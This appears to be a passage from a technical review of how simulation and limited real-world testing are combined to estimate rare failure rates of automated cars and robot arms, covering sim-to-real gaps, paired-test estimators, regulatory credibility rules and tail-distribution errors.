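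The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in an unfamiliar room. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Driving system and course | Real world | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
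| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

In total, the car failed in 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 simulated ones. The simulation missed all 7 real failures, and all 5 simulated failures were false alarms. A tester who saw only the totals might still think the simulator was roughly right.

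To find out why the depth-sensor system failed on the hard course, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs. The fault was therefore in how the system perceived the obstacles. The simulation had not revealed it because the simulated depth readings were too clean.

These samples are small. If the depth-sensor system failed at the same rate in simulation and reality, all four failures would still occur in reality about 4% of the time. The camera network's false alarms on the hard course are much harder to explain by chance. The researchers note that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and that a model car lacks some of the physics of a full-size one. They expect industrial simulators to have similar problems, but of a different size.

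Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row, but it is slow for studying rare events because it needs a physical car driving in real time. A million ten-second runs would take 116 days of continuous driving. It is better suited to checking failures that a simulator has already found, which is one of the uses the researchers propose.

### Where the gap comes from

Sensors were the main problem for the model car. In the obstacle tests, simulated camera images scored 0.21 for structural similarity to real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93 (1 means identical). Simulated depth readings were off by about 11 centimetres on average, compared with 4 for mixed reality. The camera network was trained on real images, so the artificial look of the simulated ones probably caused its false alarms.

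The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. Given identical steering commands, the real car turned left with an average radius of 1.79 metres and right with 1.14, while the simulated car's radius was 0.98 metres in both directions. A simulated car that turns too tightly can steer around an obstacle that the real one would hit. In this experiment, the driving software mostly compensated for the difference. Once the planner had the obstacles' positions, the gap between the simulated and real paths on the hard course fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

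The obstacles in these tests stood still, so the results do not show how much error comes from the behaviour of other drivers. A calculation suggests that it could be large. Suppose the tested car and a car 25 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second. The tested car brakes hard, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay. That driver needs a gap of 20 metres to stop in time after a 1-second delay, but 30 metres after a 1.5-second delay, so the slower reaction causes a crash. If every simulated driver reacts in 1 second, the simulator misses this crash. Recorded traffic is only a partial check, because it does not show how people would respond to a car that drives differently from those in the recording.

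Timing matters for a similar reason. At 20 metres per second, an extra 50-millisecond delay in the software makes the car travel another metre before it reacts. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco kept this delay nearly equal by running the driving software on the same workstation in every setting. This made the comparison fair but left out any error that a slower onboard computer would cause. Only 2 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review model the timing of the computing hardware.

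Many simulators are also non-deterministic and can give different results from the same starting conditions. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a small wheeled robot 1,000 times in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with the same controller and starting position each time. Of these runs, 44 ended in a collision.

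This randomness complicates the measurement, but it is not itself a gap, since real robots vary too. If this simulator were compared with a perfect copy of itself, using pairs of independent runs, only the first run would collide in 4.2% of pairs and only the second in another 4.2%. Without repeated runs, a tester might mistake these chance differences for missed failures and false alarms.

### What researchers compare

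Most studies of the gap between simulation and reality don't measure whether simulated and real tests have the same outcome. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 compare simulation with reality directly. 107 report measures of sensors or perception, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions or time to collision, and eight report a pass-or-fail or disengagement rate. A better image score may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car has barely enough distance to brake.

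The review groups the measurements into sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies cover at least two of these groups, and three cover all four. Even a study that covers all four may not trace an error in a camera image through to a changed test result, and the reviewers could not determine how many studies do. They call for public sets of paired tests that report all four combinations of passing and failing, so that a tester could calculate a and m for the conditions tested. This is currently hard to do from published work because 188 of the studies released no code, data or other material.

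About three-quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap, but reducing it does not guarantee a better estimate of p. If false alarms and missed failures had been cancelling each other out, removing only the false alarms would make the estimate too low. Removing them would still be useful, because engineers would spend less time investigating faults that don't exist, but the lower failure rate would not be evidence that the car is safer.

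### Formal bounds on the gap

Another approach is to prove a limit on the gap. Sangeerth and colleagues start from a simple mathematical model that predicts where their robot will be 0.01 seconds after a command. They compare this prediction with the average result in Gazebo. For every state x and command u, they seek a function γ such that

|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u),

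with a separate bound for each coordinate of the robot's position and for its direction.

The data come entirely from the model and the simulator. The researchers choose a dense set of states, try each of 441 commands in every state, and repeat each simulated step 1,000 times to estimate the average. They then fit the smallest γ of a chosen form that covers the observed differences, and add margins to account for the states between the sampled ones and for error in the averages. The number of states needed grows quickly as variables are added, so the method suits a small robot better than a car in traffic.

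γ therefore bounds the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. It says nothing about the gap between the simulator and a real robot, which the researchers assume is small and leave for future work to measure. Within the simulator, the bound was useful. The controller behind the 44 collisions took no account of the simulator's randomness, and one designed with the new bound had none in 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, that shows a collision rate below 0.3% in simulation from that starting position.

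The paper's 95.95% guarantee applies to the robot's average path, not to each run. The figure is also doubtful, because putting the paper's variances, tolerances and number of repetitions into its formula gives only about 57%.

The bound covers a single step, and it loosens as the steps add up. Ignore the randomness for a moment, and let e_k be the difference between the predicted and simulated positions after k steps. The next step can add up to γ of new error. It can also multiply the existing error by a factor L, which measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. This gives

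e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + γ, and hence e_k ≤ γ(1 + L + L² + ... + L^(k−1)).

If L is 1, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run. If L is greater than 1, it grows exponentially. If feedback from the controller keeps L below 1, it levels off at γ/(1−L). For each position coordinate, the reported γ is about 0.11 metres per step, although the robot can move only 0.01 metres in a step. If L is 1, the bound would reach four metres, the width of the robot's arena, after 36 steps, or 0.36 seconds.

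A limit on the average position does not limit the failure probability, because rare failures may hardly affect the average. To limit the failure probability, the tester would need to know the chance δ that the simulator and reality diverge at any one step. Over T steps, the simulated and real failure probabilities could differ by as much as Tδ. A ten-second run has 1,000 steps of 10 milliseconds, so to guarantee an error below one in a million, δ would have to be below one in a billion.

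### What regulators require

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence for an automated car's safety, but they ask the manufacturer to show that the simulation is credible. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26.

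Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

UN News (2026) reports that new global rules for autonomous vehicles require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft regulation manufacturers combine track tests, road tests and simulation. They must show that their simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and its supporting models and software, is credible and well understood. Authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The draft relies on this kind of safety argument rather than explicit performance figures.

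Two proposals made during the drafting show what credibility means in practice. One from June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. An April proposal from the European Commission explains how assessors should choose their own confirmatory tests. According to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, any virtual tests they choose should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

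The details are still under discussion. In October the Commission outlined further work on credibility and testing, and the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision for assessing them, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving automated driving systems. The consolidated text of March 2026 on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. It also sets criteria for judging their validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre provides technical guidance on assessing a toolchain's credibility under this regulation. UN rules for driver-assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, contain a similar annex, also published on EUR-Lex.

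The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues notes that earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios compared. Such comparisons can reveal that a simulated car turns too tightly or that a camera model produces images that are too clean, but they cannot establish a very low failure rate by themselves. Even if a manufacturer drew 300 scenarios at random from P0 and the simulation missed no real failures, the 95% upper bound on m would still be 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million.

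## How far can real tests correct a wrong simulator?

A tester who can run some real tests, but far too few to count rare failures, can use them to measure the simulator's error and remove it from the estimate. This requires paired tests, in which the tester runs the same situation once in the simulator and once in reality.

### Paired tests and the corrected estimate

The tester draws n situations at random from the conditions that the system will meet and runs each of them both ways. A further k situations from the same distribution run only in the simulator. With a failure scored as 1 and a safe run as 0, the corrected estimate is

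(average of the k simulated results) + (average over the n pairs of the real result minus the simulated result).

Suppose a system fails in 2.0% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 1,000 situations tested both ways, it fails 24 times in reality and 17 times in simulation. The corrected estimate is 2.0% + 0.7% = 2.7%, whereas the real tests alone give 2.4%. The corrected estimate is higher because the 1,000 situations happened to be slightly easy, with 17 simulated failures instead of the 20 expected from the simulator's long-run rate. If 13 of the situations produce failures in both reality and simulation, the typical error is 0.39 percentage points for the corrected estimate and 0.48 for the real tests alone. Achieving the same improvement without the simulator would take about 550 more real tests.

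The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is. The first term has mean p_sim and the second has mean p_real − p_sim, so their sum has mean p_real. A simulator that failed runs at random would add noise but not bias.

The estimate still depends on two assumptions. First, all the situations must come from the distribution that the system will meet in use, because pairs collected on quiet roads measure the simulator's error only on quiet roads. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) concede in *Sim2Val* that real data collection often favours interesting or safety-critical scenes, which breaks this assumption. Second, the tester must build the simulated copies in the same way for the pairs and for the extra runs. Crude copies only weaken the link between the real and simulated results. But if the copies in the pairs are systematically easier or harder than the extra simulated situations,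 p_sim no longer cancels and the estimate is biased.

### How much real testing the simulator saves

Luo and colleagues treat the simulated result as a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and cheap to average. They multiply the simulated results by a coefficient β, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Write F for the real result and ρ for its correlation with the simulated one. The variance of the estimate is then

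(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k+n)) × Var(F).

Real tests alone would give a variance of Var(F)/n, so the expression in the middle bracket is the share of that variance that remains. With many simulated runs, k/(k+n) is close to 1 and the share approaches 1 − ρ². When the correlation is weak, the best β is close to zero, and the estimate is close to the one from real tests alone.

In their best result, Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car came, on average, to the nearest other vehicle at intersections. They used 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated reconstruction, and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. The variance of the estimate was 82.9% lower than with the 138 real drives alone, close to the formula's maximum of 85% for this number of simulated drives. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken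 807 real drives.

Every drive helps to estimate an average distance, but only the failures give much information about a failure rate. The same researchers also estimated the share of runs in which the time to collision fell below one second, using a simulation that needs less compute to predict the result of one that needs more. The correlation was only 0.43, so with their 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the formula gives a variance reduction of about 13%.

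A weak correlation can sometimes be improved. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07, and using the simulator cut the variance of the estimate by less than 0.5%. Training a small model on 50 of the 200 pairs of simulated and real errors, to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, raised the correlation to about 0.62. The variance still fell by only 6% overall, because the 50 training pairs could not also be used in the estimate.

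*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to data without matched pairs. It trains a neural network to predict the real result from whatever data is available, such as tests of earlier software or tests in another country. It then averages the network's predictions over many unlabelled situations from the target conditions, and corrects that average with real tests that the network did not train on. As before, the correction cancels the network's bias, even if that bias is large. The method reduced the variance by 15 to 20% when data from the United States helped to evaluate a driving policy in Germany, and by 38.4% when results from five earlier policies helped to evaluate a sixth. The unlabelled situations and the real tests used for the correction must still come from the conditions of deployment, and *X4Val* leaves tail risks to future work.

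### Robot arms

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for robot arms, called SureSim. It is based on prediction-powered inference, which uses a few true measurements to correct many machine predictions, such as galaxy classifications. In SureSim, the simulated trials are the predictions, and the correction, called the "rectifier", is the average real-minus-simulated difference.

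The robot arm picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, under two control policies. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model tuned on seven objects. Each trial was scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). Each comparison used 60 pairs and up to 700 or 2,100 extra simulations.

| Policy and starting positions | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Hardware trials saved |
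|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In a large sample, cutting the variance nearly in half would save nearly half the trials. The saving for the tomato policy was smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals guaranteed to hold in small samples, which are wider.

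In the third case, using the simulator made the intervals wider than those from real trials alone, however many simulations were run, because the difference between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to satisfy the matching assumption. The researchers made the simulated copies of their 120 real objects from photographs, but took the objects for the extra simulations from existing 3D libraries. For π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, against 0.825 in the real trials. If the library objects are harder, the estimate is too low, and the guarantee on the interval does not cover this error. Badithela and colleagues say they would ideally draw both sets from one large collection of real objects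 with matching 3D models, but that no such collection exists. Other robotics researchers have still adopted the estimator. For example, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses it to score fine manipulation.

### Why the gains shrink for rare failures

π0 succeeded almost every time from the three easy positions, which left few failures for the simulator to predict. A safe car presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

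Let c be the probability that a situation ends in failure both in reality and in simulation. When failures are rare, the correlation between the two results is about

ρ ≈ c / √(p_real × p_sim).

If both rates equal p and half of the real failures also occur in simulation, then c = p/2 and ρ is about 0.5. By the variance formula, even unlimited simulation then reduces the number of real tests needed by at most 25%. The next table applies this to a failure probability of one in a million and a typical error of 10%.

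| Share of real failures that also fail in simulation | Largest saving | Real tests still needed |
|---|---|---|
| none (no simulator) | 0 | 100 million |
| 50% | 25% | 75 million |
| 80% | 64% | 36 million |
| 90% | 81% | 19 million |
| 99% | 98% | 2 million |

A simulator would need to reproduce nearly all real failures, in the same situations where they occur, to make the number of real tests practical. For a given overlap between simulated and real failures, a system that is ten times safer still needs ten times as many real tests.

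When the two rates differ, ρ² is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, multiplied by the share of simulated failures that are real. Both can be low even when the simulator is usually right. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one. The two agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly all of the agreement was on passes, and both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. By the paper's figures, the fast simulators reproduced 11% and 25% of the failures in the detailed ones, and only 6.5% and 9.3% of the fast simulators' own failures recurred there. Multiplying gives values of ρ² below 0.03. If the gap between a simulator and the road were as wide and the failures were rare, the simulator would save less than 3% of the real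 tests. (The paper's text and its figures disagree about whether missed failures or false alarms were more common, but exchanging the two leaves the products unchanged.)

The overlap between simulated and real failures is hard to measure, because measuring it also requires real failures. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated statistical tests for association, keeping the number of rare events fixed while adding more observations without them. The standard correlation test's chance of detecting a real association stayed between 50 and 60%. A million miles driven without a failure therefore provide little evidence about whether the simulator fails in the same situations as the real system.

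Pairs without a missed failure also cannot support a very low bound. If 10,000 pairs contain no missed failure, then m, the probability of a failure that occurs only in reality, is at most 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Adding a simulated failure rate of one in a million gives an upper bound on p_real of 3.01 in 10,000, and lowering the simulated rate to one in a billion reduces the bound only to 3.00 in 10,000. If none of the 10,000 real runs failed at all, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 10,000 without any simulator.

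The simulator does tighten the bound when it has reproduced real failures. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 real runs fail and all 20 also fail in simulation. The count of real failures alone gives an upper bound of 2.9 in 1,000. If many simulated runs give an estimate of 2 in 1,000 for p_sim, the paired runs lower the bound to 2.3 in 1,000.

An ordinary confidence interval can hide the limit near 3/n. If the real and simulated results agree in every pair, the estimated variance of their difference is zero, so the interval is calculated as if the correction were exactly zero. Badithela and colleagues raise a related objection to the intervals in Sim2Val, which rely on a variance estimated from few pairs. When they used one simulator to stand in for reality, those intervals seemed to contain the true value less often as they added more simulated runs.

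Testers can get more from a fixed number of real tests by concentrating them where the simulator predicts danger. Suppose they can run 10,000 tests, the simulator flags one situation in 1,000, and the real system fails in a tenth of the flagged situations. Running 1,000 tests on flagged situations would measure their contribution to the overall failure rate, 1 in 10,000, to within about 10%. Random testing would need about a million runs for the same precision. But any failures the simulator missed lie in the other 99.9% of situations. If testers sample those at random with the remaining 9,000 tests and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on their contribution is still about 3.3 in 10,000.

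### Using several simulators

The correction also works through a chain of simulators. A fast simulator supplies a rough average, a smaller number of runs in a detailed simulator corrects it, and real tests correct the result again:

average(fast) + average(detailed − fast) + average(real − detailed).

*Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) treats the available test methods as models of differing fidelity. It fits one statistical model to all their results and uses that model to choose the most informative next test.

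*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) repeatedly chooses a recorded driving segment and a simulator to run it in, looking for the pair that most reduces uncertainty about the failure rate per unit of computation. It models a simpler simulator's score as the detailed simulator's score plus an error that varies from segment to segment. The variance of its estimates was 15 times smaller than with crude Monte Carlo and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling. The method estimates p_sim, the failure rate in the detailed simulator, with less computation, but it doesn't correct for differences between that simulator and the road.

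Other methods combine simulators to find failures. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses failures from a fast simulator as starting points for a search in a detailed one, which filters out those that do not carry over. SimFusion trains a classifier to predict where the fast and detailed simulators will agree, and runs the detailed one only on scenarios where agreement is doubtful. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. However, in the two cases reported, 16 to 20% of a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator failed when rerun in the detailed one. Missing such failures does little harm in a search that has found many others, but a failure rate that counted those scenarios as safe would be far too low.

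Requiring several simulators to agree has a similar drawback. It discards glitches, but also any real failure that only one simulator is good enough to reproduce. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) count a lane-keeping failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of their simulators. Searching with two simulators at once instead of one raised the share of valid failures from 47% to 70%. They assume that a failure common to all three is a true defect, but did not check this on real roads.

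### Accepting a simulator because its near misses match

If real tests are too few to correct the simulator, a tester might use them to decide whether to trust it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal acceptance test. A simulator passes if, with a stated confidence, its estimated failure rate lies within a stated margin of the rate on the road. The tester then uses it for large-scale testing and checks it again as more road data arrive.

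Their worked example counts near misses as failures and requires 95% confidence that the failure rates on the road and in the simulator differ by no more than 2 percentage points. Near misses occur in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, which gives a probability of 0.83 that the rates are within the margin, so the simulator fails the 0.95 requirement.

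The tester then doubles the simulated runs to 4,000 and finds 102 near misses, which raises the probability to 0.91. Further runs would add little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. So the engineers improve the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just passes. In 50,000 further runs it produces 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%.

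That narrow interval describes the simulator. To apply it to the road, the tester has to add the 2-point margin on either side, which widens it to 0.7 to 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios alone give about 2.1 to 5.4%, so the 50,000 simulated runs have not made the road estimate more precise. Adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 500 scenarios is also risky, because it may come to match their chance features. Using fresh road data for the final check would prevent this.

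Agreement on near misses is even weaker evidence about crashes. The crash rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the share of near misses that become crashes, and the acceptance test checks only the near-miss rate. Suppose near misses occur in 3% of scenarios both on the road and in the simulator. On the road, 1 in 1,000 of them becomes a crash, but the simulated brakes work slightly too well, so only 1 in 10,000 does in the simulator. The simulated crash rate is then ten times too low, even though the near-miss rates match.

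The road data in the example could not reveal this. Even if none of the 17 observed near misses was a crash, the true share of crashes among near misses could be as high as about one in six. Multiplying that share by the 3.4% near-miss rate gives a crash rate of up to about 0.6%, the same bound that the rule of three gives for 500 scenarios without a crash.

Applying the acceptance test directly to crashes would not help, because almost any simulator would pass. With no crashes in 500 road scenarios and none in 2,000 simulated ones, the two estimates agree exactly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small samples will usually contain no rare failures and that their normal approximation then breaks down. They add that two equal rates can come from quite different failures, and that missing a hazard is much worse than raising a false alarm, although the test treats the two alike. The test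 is more useful for rejecting simulators, because there is little reason to trust the crash rate of a simulator that gets the rate of common near misses badly wrong.

### Combining simulated and road evidence

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a positive case for a simulator also needs other evidence, such as the quality of its physical models, and that a Bayesian argument should combine all the evidence. The road-testing calculation that starts from a prior confidence in the car's safety already does part of this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that this confidence can come from simulation and from checks of the car's safety subsystems, and that failure-free simulated driving strengthens it. Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, so the method requires only partial statements, such as this confidence and the lowest failure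 rate that current technology could achieve. It then uses the prior that gives the lowest final confidence among all those consistent with the statements.

The chance that the simulator would pass an unsafe car limits how much simulation can raise the initial confidence. Suppose engineers start at even odds that the car is safe, and a safe car would pass every simulated test. If there is a 1 in 9 chance that the simulator is so mild that an unsafe car would also pass every test, then a car that passes them all has 9 to 1 odds of being safe, or 90% confidence. A billion more simulated miles would not raise the odds further, because a simulator that mild would pass an unsafe car on those miles too.

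Road testing then has to supply the rest. In the earlier example, the car is either ten times safer than human drivers or only as safe. If the chance that the simulator would pass the unsafe car is 1 in 9, simulation gets the engineers to 90% confidence, and they need about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95%. If the chance is 1 in 4, simulation gets them only to 80%, and they need about 159 million miles. Better evidence that the simulator is not too mild would therefore replace about 80 million miles of driving. But the engineers would have to justify whichever figure they used, and they can use pairs to do so only for failures common enough to observe.

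Attempts to use road data conservatively can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if the data lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* for a monitor that decides whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre or intervene. If the log records only that the monitor made an error, an assessor cannot tell a needless intervention from a missed danger.

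When the monitor intervenes or a human safety driver takes over during a paired test on a public road, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The tester has to reconstruct the missing outcome, usually in simulation, so the real half of the pair then depends on a model too. This affects the pairs that matter most, because people and monitors intervene when a crash seems likely.

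## What happens when the environment distribution is fitted to limited data?

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong failure probability if its conditions are drawn from the wrong distribution. Engineers usually build the environment distribution, P0, by choosing a family of distributions, such as the normal, and fitting it to recorded data. The data contain many ordinary conditions but very few of the extreme ones that cause most failures.

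### A small error in the spread

Suppose a system fails when one normally distributed quantity, such as a crosswind, exceeds a fixed limit. Engineers estimate the standard deviation from data and find that the limit lies 5 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability p is 2.9 × 10^−7. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than their estimate, the limit lies only 4.55 true standard deviations above the mean, and p is 2.7 × 10^−6, more than nine times what they calculated. At this distance from the mean, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes p by about 26%.

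A standard deviation estimated from n independent observations has a typical relative error of 1/√(2n), so 50 observations leave an error of 10%. If the engineers have chosen the right family of distributions, estimating p to within 10% by fitting takes about 36,000 observations, compared with 350 million runs for crude counting. The interval that Xie, Nelson and Barton construct for simulations covers the remaining estimation error. But the data provide little evidence that the family is right, because 36,000 draws from a normal distribution would include roughly one value beyond 4 standard deviations and probably none beyond 5.

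### Cutting off the tail of an input

Some failures happen when several inputs add up, as when ten processing delays together make a car brake too late. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied the chance that a sum of n independent inputs exceeds a high limit, and how much that chance changes if the largest values of each input are removed. Limited data have much the same effect, because an engineer who samples inputs from recorded values can never draw one larger than the largest recorded.

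The effect depends on whether the inputs have light or heavy tails. For example, if the sum of ten normal inputs exceeds a limit once in 100,000 runs, removing the top 1 in 1,000 values of each input lowers p, the probability of exceeding the limit, by only about a third. The sum usually reaches the limit because all ten inputs are moderately high, at about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and most of these combinations include no value above the cutoff of 3.1 standard deviations.

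If the inputs instead follow Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, the limit is about 42. The sum usually reaches it because one input is close to 42 while the other nine are ordinary, which probability theorists call the principle of one big jump. The cutoff removes every value above 7.2, so at least six inputs would have to be close to the cutoff at the same time, and almost all of p is lost. Huang and colleagues also found errors nearly as large as p for this distribution, in simulations with the same cutoff and a similar p.

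Their theorems make the contrast precise as the number of inputs, n, grows. The heavy-tailed result applies to inputs with a power-law tail and finite variance, and to a limit well above the expected sum. Let g be the gap between the limit and the expected sum. The error approaches 100% of p if the cutoff is below roughly g/√(log n), and is guaranteed to vanish if the cutoff grows faster than g raised to some power greater than one. For light-tailed inputs, with a limit proportional to n, a cutoff that grows like log n is enough.

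By the same reasoning, a tester with heavy-tailed inputs needs on the order of n/p observations, because the largest recorded value has to be about as large as the one big jump. For ten inputs and a p of 1 in 100,000, that is a million observations. For exponentially distributed inputs, the paper's rough formula gives about 330. Huang and colleagues call this analysis intuitive and not fully rigorous, but their experiments agree with it. With ten inputs, heavy-tailed estimates from a million observations were about as good as light-tailed estimates from a thousand.

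Needing n/p observations removes much of the benefit of simulation. Each real run supplies n inputs, so collecting n/p observations takes 1/p real runs, and a tester watching those runs would expect to see about one failure anyway.

Tails that fall faster than a power law can also cause this problem. Estimates were worse for lognormal inputs, whose logarithms are normally distributed, than for inputs from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, although the lognormal tail eventually falls faster. Traffic researchers often model drivers' reaction times as lognormal.

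### Why the bootstrap misses the error

The bootstrap is the standard way to measure the effect of limited data. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the recorded values, allowing repeats, and recalculates p. The spread of the estimates over many repetitions gives a confidence interval.

For normal inputs and an event probability p near 1 in 100,000, Huang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 observations. Those intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as p, correctly showing that the data were inadequate. For the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time until there were 10 million observations. If the recorded data contain no very large value, the resampled data sets don't either, so they all give a p near zero and the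 analyst wrongly concludes that the estimate is precise.

Fitting a tail to the largest observed values lets the simulation draw values beyond them. Huang and colleagues did this with the generalized Pareto curve, which extreme value theory also supplies for near misses, on a problem where p is 5.7 × 10^−8. When they fitted the curve by maximum likelihood to the top 0.5% of a million observations, the interval contained the true value in 29 of 30 repetitions, but it never did when they used the top 5%. The top 5% includes data too far from the extremes to follow the fitted curve closely, and the large sample produced a narrow interval around the wrong value.

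They recommend first checking whether the data look heavy-tailed. Of the estimators they tried, the moment estimator classified their test cases correctly but could not rank them by tail heaviness. If the tail is heavy, they advise collecting well over n/p observations or, if that is not possible, allowing for a large underestimate in any decision.

### Normal and power-law drivers

In a traffic simulation, much of P0 describes what other drivers do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tested how much the assumed shape of this behaviour's distribution affects the crash rate. They trained neural networks on recorded traffic to predict a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. The network for human drivers used the previous 2.4 seconds of motion, for the car and up to eight neighbours, to predict an expected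 acceleration and a standard deviation. The residual is the actual acceleration minus the expected value, divided by the standard deviation, and it measures how far the driver departed from the prediction.

They then compared two distributions for the residual. One was the standard normal. The other was a shifted power law,

P(|residual| > s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k),

where a sets the scale and k is negative, with values further from zero giving a heavier tail. This is the generalized Pareto curve again, fitted here to all departures from the prediction and not only to the extreme ones.

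In the simulation, every car drew a new residual at each 0.2-second step. With normally distributed residuals, simulated human drivers based on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. Chen and colleagues compared this with a real-world rate of about 2 crashes per million miles, which would have produced about 70. With the shifted power law, the simulated rate was 3.1 per million miles. For automated cars based on Waymo's data, the power law gave 1.3 crashes per million miles against a reference range of 0.6 to 1.0, and the normal model again gave far too few. Nobody had adjusted the power-law model to match crash statistics, which makes its agreement with them more impressive.

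However, the agreement is loose. The paper reports a test statistic of 0.88 for the human power-law result, which by its formula implies only about 1.3 million simulated miles, or four crashes. Four crashes are compatible with any rate from about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The highD recordings also cover only 16.5 hours at six motorway sites, with no junctions or pedestrians, while the reference rate comes from American crash statistics.

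It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the shape of the tail. According to the curve fitted to Waymo's data, about 3% of residuals exceed 5. That is one every six or seven seconds of driving, so most of them cannot be emergencies. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 2.1 instead of 1, so the network had evidently underestimated the ordinary spread. The table compares the fitted curve with the standard normal and with a normal distribution of the same spread.

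| Size of residual | Standard normal | Normal with standard deviation 2.1 | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 0.00006% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Above 10 | practically zero | 0.00014% | 0.47% |

At 5, correcting the spread removes most of the difference, but at 10 the shape of the distribution matters far more. Chen and colleagues ran their crash simulations only with the standard normal and the power law, so too small a spread may partly explain the zero crashes. A run with a wider normal distribution would show how many crashes the heavy tail adds.

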